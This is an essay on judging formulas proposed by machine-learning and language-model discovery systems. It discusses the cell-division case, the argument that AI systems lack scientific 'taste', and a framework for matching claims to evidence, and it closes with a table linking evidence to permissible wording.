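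Researchers who get a formula from an algorithm have sometimes been reluctant to admit it. Quanta Magazine's *Powerful ‘Machine Scientists’ Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* describes how Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo studied cell division in 2017 with the biophysicist Xavier Trepat. Many biologists believed a cell divides once it exceeds a certain size. Trepat's group had measured the cells' shapes, the forces on them and a dozen other characteristics.

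Guimerà and Sales-Pardo gave these data to their then-unpublished symbolic regression program, the "machine scientist". Within minutes it returned a short equation that predicted division ten times more accurately than any equation based on a single characteristic. The important quantity was the cell's size multiplied by how hard its neighbours squeeze it, a product with units of energy.

Guimerà recalls thinking that the team could not simply present an algorithm's answer, because "No reviewer is going to accept that". They therefore ran a second analysis, testing hundreds of pairs of variables by hand regardless of their biological meaning. It found the same product as the program had, and the team reported it in *Nature Cell Biology* in 2018. According to Quanta Magazine, the second analysis was designed to recover the program's answer.

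The formula may well be right, but the second analysis added little evidence for it. The researchers already knew that the answer was a pair of variables when they decided to test pairs. A reader of the paper would also think the search had covered only hundreds of candidates, when the program had searched a much larger space. Reviewers who reject algorithms on principle encourage this kind of concealment, and they lose the record they need to judge how much luck was involved. A better second test would use new cells. If division depends on the product of size and pressure, large cells under light pressure and small cells under heavy pressure should be equally likely to divide when their products are equal.

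### Judgement that current systems may lack

Two publications from 2026 address how far to trust underived formulas proposed by language models. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues argue that current discovery systems do not appear to have "taste", meaning a physicist's sense of which of several adequate explanations is likely to hold elsewhere, based on symmetry, simplicity and coherence with other theory.

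One example is the Lorentz transformations, which relate measurements of space and time made by observers in relative motion. Physicists first introduced these formulas to fit the results of electromagnetic experiments. Albert Einstein then derived them from simple principles, chiefly that the speed of light is the same for every observer. Both versions predict the same observations, so Einstein's could not score higher on any measure based on those observations. But his principles apply to every physical process, including ones that nobody had considered.

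The argument identifies a real gap in scores based on fit, and the weak link between fit and validity in SciLaws-Bench is consistent with it. But the claim about taste is a judgement that the paper does not test by experiment. It also acknowledges that much of taste is a preference for simple explanations that connect to existing theory. A user can include some of that preference in the score or the validity checks. Language models can also now contribute to theory as well as fitting, as the jamming proof showed.

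Human taste is fallible too. Planck was convinced that simpler laws are more general, so he long took Wien's law to be universal, until measurements changed his mind. Taste is therefore a sensible way to choose which formula to test next, but a poor substitute for testing it.

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues also warn that a correction can hide a discovery by removing a discrepancy. In 1998, two teams set out to measure how quickly the expansion of the universe was slowing down and found that it was speeding up. If they had let a program add a free correction to the brightness of distant supernovae, the correction might have matched the data and concealed the result. If a refinement removes a persistent error, the user should therefore ask what caused the error before using the refinement routinely.

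### Matching the claim to the evidence

The other proposal, from Hongmin Li's *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), concerns what a paper may say. Li treats a scientific claim as having four parts: the hypothesis, how strongly the author asserts it, the conditions it covers, and its status, such as possible, supported or demonstrated. Evidence "licenses" a claim if it provides all the support the field requires for that claim. Otherwise, the author incurs what Li calls epistemic debt. The author can remove this debt by collecting more evidence, weakening the claim or narrowing its conditions.

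Li also sets out a ladder of seven levels: a proposed hypothesis, support from computation, support from one experiment, independent replication, a causal mechanism, a general regularity and a practical application. Li judges that much of the evidence from AI systems lies between computational support and independent replication, but that public statements tend towards the upper levels.

One of Li's examples is A-Lab, a robotic laboratory often credited with discovering 43 new materials. After a correction and further debate, Li considers a narrower claim justified, that the laboratory could propose, make and analyse target compounds automatically. Whether any of the compounds were new depends on further checks. Li also asks authors to state the stronger claim that their evidence does not support, and to apply the same standard to titles and press releases, where the implied claims can be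 stronger than those in the text.

The pendulum fit would support the claim that T0(1 + 0.0667θ²) gives the period of a rigid pendulum to within about 0.12% for swings up to 60°, but not the claims that 0.0667 is a constant of mechanics or that the formula holds for larger swings.

The ladder fits underived formulas less well than the rest of the proposal does. It places a general regularity above a causal mechanism, but Balmer's formula was a general regularity for 28 years before anyone knew the mechanism. Hongmin Li does say each field must adapt the levels. The framework is also one author's conceptual proposal, and nobody has yet shown that papers written under it make fewer false claims. Its practical advantage is that a reviewer can ask for a narrower claim instead of accepting or rejecting the whole formula.

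### Three uses and what each requires

The historical formulas suggest that a formula needs different evidence depending on whether it is used to make predictions, guide a search or develop a theory. Wien's law still predicts visible light accurately, although it is wrong in the infrared. The Titius–Bode rule gave astronomers a reason to search the gap where they found Ceres, even though it is not a law. Planck's formula led to a new theory only after he had found an assumption behind it and others had found independent evidence for that assumption.

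A user who relies on the formula for prediction should decide in advance when to stop trusting it. Suppose its stated error band should contain 95% of new readings. If the band is accurate, one in 20 independent readings will fall outside it on average, and four or more in 20 will do so only about 1.6% of the time. Four misses in 20 are therefore a reasonable signal to stop and investigate. If an error could injure someone or go unnoticed for a long time, the user should set a stricter limit and keep calculating the base theory's prediction for comparison.

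An underived formula can also give a reason to revise the base theory, by showing that the theory fails in a consistent way, but it cannot identify which assumption to replace. The square brackets in the table mark what the author has to fill in.

| Use | Evidence required | Wording a paper may use | What should withdraw trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction within the tested range | A win over the refitted base theory on sealed data; tests of the input combinations that will occur in use; no failed validity check in that range | "For [range], the formula predicts [quantity] to within [error]. We have not derived it and have not tested it outside this range." | Too many new readings outside the stated error; inputs beyond the tested range; a change of instrument, material or simulation that nobody has retested |
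| Working hypothesis | A gain on held-out data; the same term in repeated searches; a measurable prediction on which the formula and the base theory disagree | "The term in [variable] suggests that [cause] affects [quantity]. If so, [experiment] should show [result]." | Failure of that prediction; an equally good formula without the term; a term that still helps when the supposed cause is absent |
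| Revision of the theory | Success in several kinds of experiment with the shared constants fixed; agreement with the base theory wherever that theory works; a derivation from a changed assumption that has independent support | Before a derivation: "The base theory fails in [conditions]. This formula describes the failure, but we do not know its cause." After one: "Replacing [old assumption] with [new assumption] gives this formula, and [separate result] supports the change." | An instrument fault or data error that accounts for the gain; an independent measurement that contradicts a constant; evidence against the new assumption |
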